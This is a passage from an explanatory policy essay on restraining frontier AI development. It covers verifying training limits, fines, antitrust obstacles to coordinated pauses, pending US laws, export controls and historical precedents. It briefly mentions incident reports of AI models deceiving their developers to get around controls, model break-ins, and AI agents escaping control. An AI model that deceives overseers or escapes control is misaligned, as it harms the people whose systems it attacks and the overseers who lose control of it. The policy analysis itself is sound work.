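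Nobody could read every task, but a random sample would probably catch a large violation. If 2% of the tasks broke the rules, an evaluator who read 100 of them would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 10%, and the evaluator would have to read roughly 2,000 tasks to reach 87%. This assumes that the evaluator can recognize a prohibited task, which depends on how the rules define one.

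It also assumes that the company hands over the real list. Yonadav Shavit, then a Harvard researcher, proposed a way to check this in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors would later re-run short stretches of the declared training to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. If the company had left its hacking tasks off the list, the re-runs wouldn't match the snapshots. The method would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model makes many random attempts at each task.

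Evaluators embedded in AI companies may find violations without having the power to stop them. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks they are fundamentally different. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, gives her reasons. Examiners at a large bank can order it to drop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. The evaluators in Amodei's September plan could only investigate and report. Hill said that if companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore what they find, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

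Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, confirmed that evaluators have no veto but said they can force a company to make an informed decision. In his experience, testing a model from outside can show whether it can do something dangerous, but judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, tools, permissions and logs. Even then, a serious risk might appear only in a combination of circumstances that no tester had tried. Hill also conceded that banking supervision is far from perfect. It has failed to prevent major collapses, and critics often accuse supervisors of getting too close to the banks.

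Compute monitoring would reveal less about training, but companies and countries might accept it more readily because it exposes fewer secrets. Chip sales, electricity use and the location of large data centres can show that somebody is running a very large computing job. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported chips. But in outcome-based reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. A company that had agreed to stop training agents could therefore claim that its computing was serving customers.

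Incident reports show what a model did. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a company had promised not to train hacking skill, a report of a skilled break-in by its model would be good evidence that the company had broken its promise or that the model had developed the skill without being trained for it.

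But companies can report only what they find. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its break-ins, and a company that searched less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report. Punishing every reported incident would give companies a reason to search less, so a regulator should probably reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

### What cheating would have to cost

Fines might have to be much larger than current laws allow to deter cheating. By the earlier estimate, a one-quarter stall in sales would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $8 billion. If a company could avoid that loss by cheating, and inspectors would catch it half the time, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion to make cheating unprofitable. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general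 models, which is about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales.

An order to stop would be easier to match to the offence. If a company gained three months by secretly training when it had agreed not to, a regulator could bar it from training or using frontier models for six months. Companies in an agreement could similarly threaten to resume training as soon as they caught a rival cheating, but that would also harm the public. It would also work badly if the rival were already too far ahead to catch up with.

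### Why rivals can't simply sign an agreement

In the United States, an agreement with penalties could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without examining the justification. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to stop developing agents would look like an agreement to limit output.

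Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, designed the most developed scheme for a coordinated pause. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. They then investigate the capability, reduce the danger and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the legal danger grows with the commitment:

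| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate; one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High; a court might condemn it without considering safety |
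| A statute requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court, because commitments, notifications, verification and penalties help prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A looser agreement might be enough if rivals would hold back once they could trust one another, as in the two-firm example with the higher risks. If each would still rather cheat, they need a binding agreement, which carries the greatest legal risk.

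Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, which the court called "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat a monitored pause in AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

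A developer can still delay its own model without legal trouble, so antitrust law is no excuse for doing nothing. Publicly offering to slow down if others do is a little legally riskier. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, an advertising company, of inviting a rival to collude through remarks on an earnings call, although that case was about prices. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) finds a similar problem in OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping the rival would presumably require its consent, and the two would then have an agreement to limit output.

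### What government could change

Felstead considers a legal duty to stop the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. His other suggestions would make voluntary cooperation safer:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so the amendment would have to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.
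- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. This would let companies warn each other about a dangerous capability, but it wouldn't clearly let them agree to stop building it.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. By June 2026, they had opened a public inquiry into new ones.
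- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they adopt it.

The last two are quicker but weaker, because a favorable opinion from a federal agency doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The waiver that Amodei wants would therefore be much more useful as a statute than as a promise not to prosecute. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, since the same companies could use one to raise prices or divide up customers.

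### Rules that reach training

The American laws now in force mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company could therefore be fined for training a capability that it promised in its framework not to train, but the law doesn't require it to make such a promise.

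The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lists model capabilities that might create such risks, including models' ability to act autonomously, plan far ahead, automate AI research and recognise when they are being evaluated. Signatories agree to consider these capabilities, but the code doesn't prohibit them, and each company makes the first judgement of its own risks. Meta refused to sign in 2025, although the act still applies to it.

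*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit what the companies may train.

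Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the White House's message to be that companies should press ahead. The White House has since become a little firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors.

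Government testing has so far focused on release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before public release. The companies may provide versions with fewer safeguards so testers can see what the model itself can do. In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished it by August 1, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day the government was due to brief them.

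Congress has three serious proposals, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have evaluators test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill for uniform national rules on audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would more or less formalise what the Trump administration already does.

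The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The most obvious input is computing power, but a regulator might argue that practice tasks also count. If so, CAISI could restrict training on long jobs or hacking, if it could define them.

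Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once. If the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

Anthropic's position has moved towards this kind of law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the company was showing to lawmakers by October. The draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have allowed developers to pay their evaluators and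 would have overridden some state laws.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted stricter regulation. Parekh reports that his outline would require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government or licensed testers block a model's training as well as its release. Developers would also have to stop at certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

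The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, commits its signatories to much less. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could it limit training? |
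|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only where a company has limited itself in its own framework |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No; companies monitor training |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No power to set the pace; the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No power to set the pace; the government must approve releases |
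| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through limits on inputs or on the growth of capabilities |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Yes, through capability thresholds and testers who can block training |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No |

### A wait before the next generation

Amodei's most specific proposal would make every frontier company wait, as Anthropic now does, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time.

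The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day version absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

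The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research twice as fast, a company that waits 60 days still does as much work as it would in 30 days with the new model, so it loses only 30 days. Over six generations, the 14-day wait would delay the company by 42 days, and the proposed legal wait by six to nine months. If the new model made research ten times as fast, each 60-day wait would delay the company by 54 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when self-improvement is fastest, which is when its supporters most want them.

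Defining this restriction is easier than defining agentic training. An evaluator could look through a company's logs to see who used the new model and for what. Disputes would still arise, because Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use the model immediately, and a better grader or monitoring tool can also help train the next model. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law applied only to gains of more than 10%, five gains of 10% would compound to 61%.

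Outsiders can verify some of Anthropic's other measures without an inspector. Parekh says the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Outsiders can see whether it has released such a model, though not whether it is using one internally.

### Acting on a single company

Governments can restrict AI models without waiting for an agreement or a new AI law. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and US rules can treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the country as an export. A government with this power can act against one company's models without the consent of that company's rivals, and the company can comply without antitrust risk.

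Export controls are a poor way to restrain training because they limit only where a model or the knowledge behind it may go. The developer can still train more capable models and use them at home. Controls on a single company also let its rivals take the customers it loses. If officials imposed controls whenever a new model alarmed them, developers might become less willing to report what their models can do. A rule that applied to every frontier developer at a threshold known in advance would avoid some of these problems.

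### China and the hotline

An American law could cover the leading companies, but it would slow the world's progress only until Chinese developers caught up. China's government has dismissed the American campaign for pacing as a Cold War tactic. But a Chinese national standards committee warned in a September 2024 safety framework that AI might become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These positions are consistent if China wants international rules but suspects that a slowdown designed in America would preserve America's lead.

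The American and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on accidents. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei praised in his November essay. If escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither side would learn from the hotline what the other was training, and each government would decide which incidents to report.

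Embedded evaluators would be much harder to extend to China, because an inspector who could read a company's practice tasks would also learn its commercial secrets, and perhaps military ones. Each country would more easily accept inspectors who counted chips or checked electricity use. A US–China agreement would therefore probably have to limit computing power, which would hold back medical research and translation as well as agents. Domestic law could be more selective, because a government can send inspectors into its own companies.

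### A pause that held and a treaty that failed

Scientists have paused a specific kind of research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as putting new toxin genes into bacteria. Biologists appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with containment rules. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from laboratories that ignored them.

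OpenAI's August pause also began as a halt and ended with better containment. But Berg's group could name the genes and organisms to avoid, and nobody can describe agentic training that precisely. The biologists' moratorium also lasted only seven months, in a field with no products to sell. Those who obeyed it risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that stopped building agents could lose half its revenue. Much of the biology research also depended on public grants, so governments could easily enforce the rules that followed.

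The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that a treaty without verification can fail to restrain a country that signs it. It bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't acknowledge the programme until 1992.

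That treaty had the same problem of definition that a ban on dangerous AI agents would have, because similar equipment and skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Sverdlovsk leak also shows the risk of relying on governments to report their own accidents. But frontier AI development should be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and its researchers often change employers and speak in public. Inspectors could probably find the data centre, but they would have trouble telling whether the model inside was learning to repair software or to break into it.
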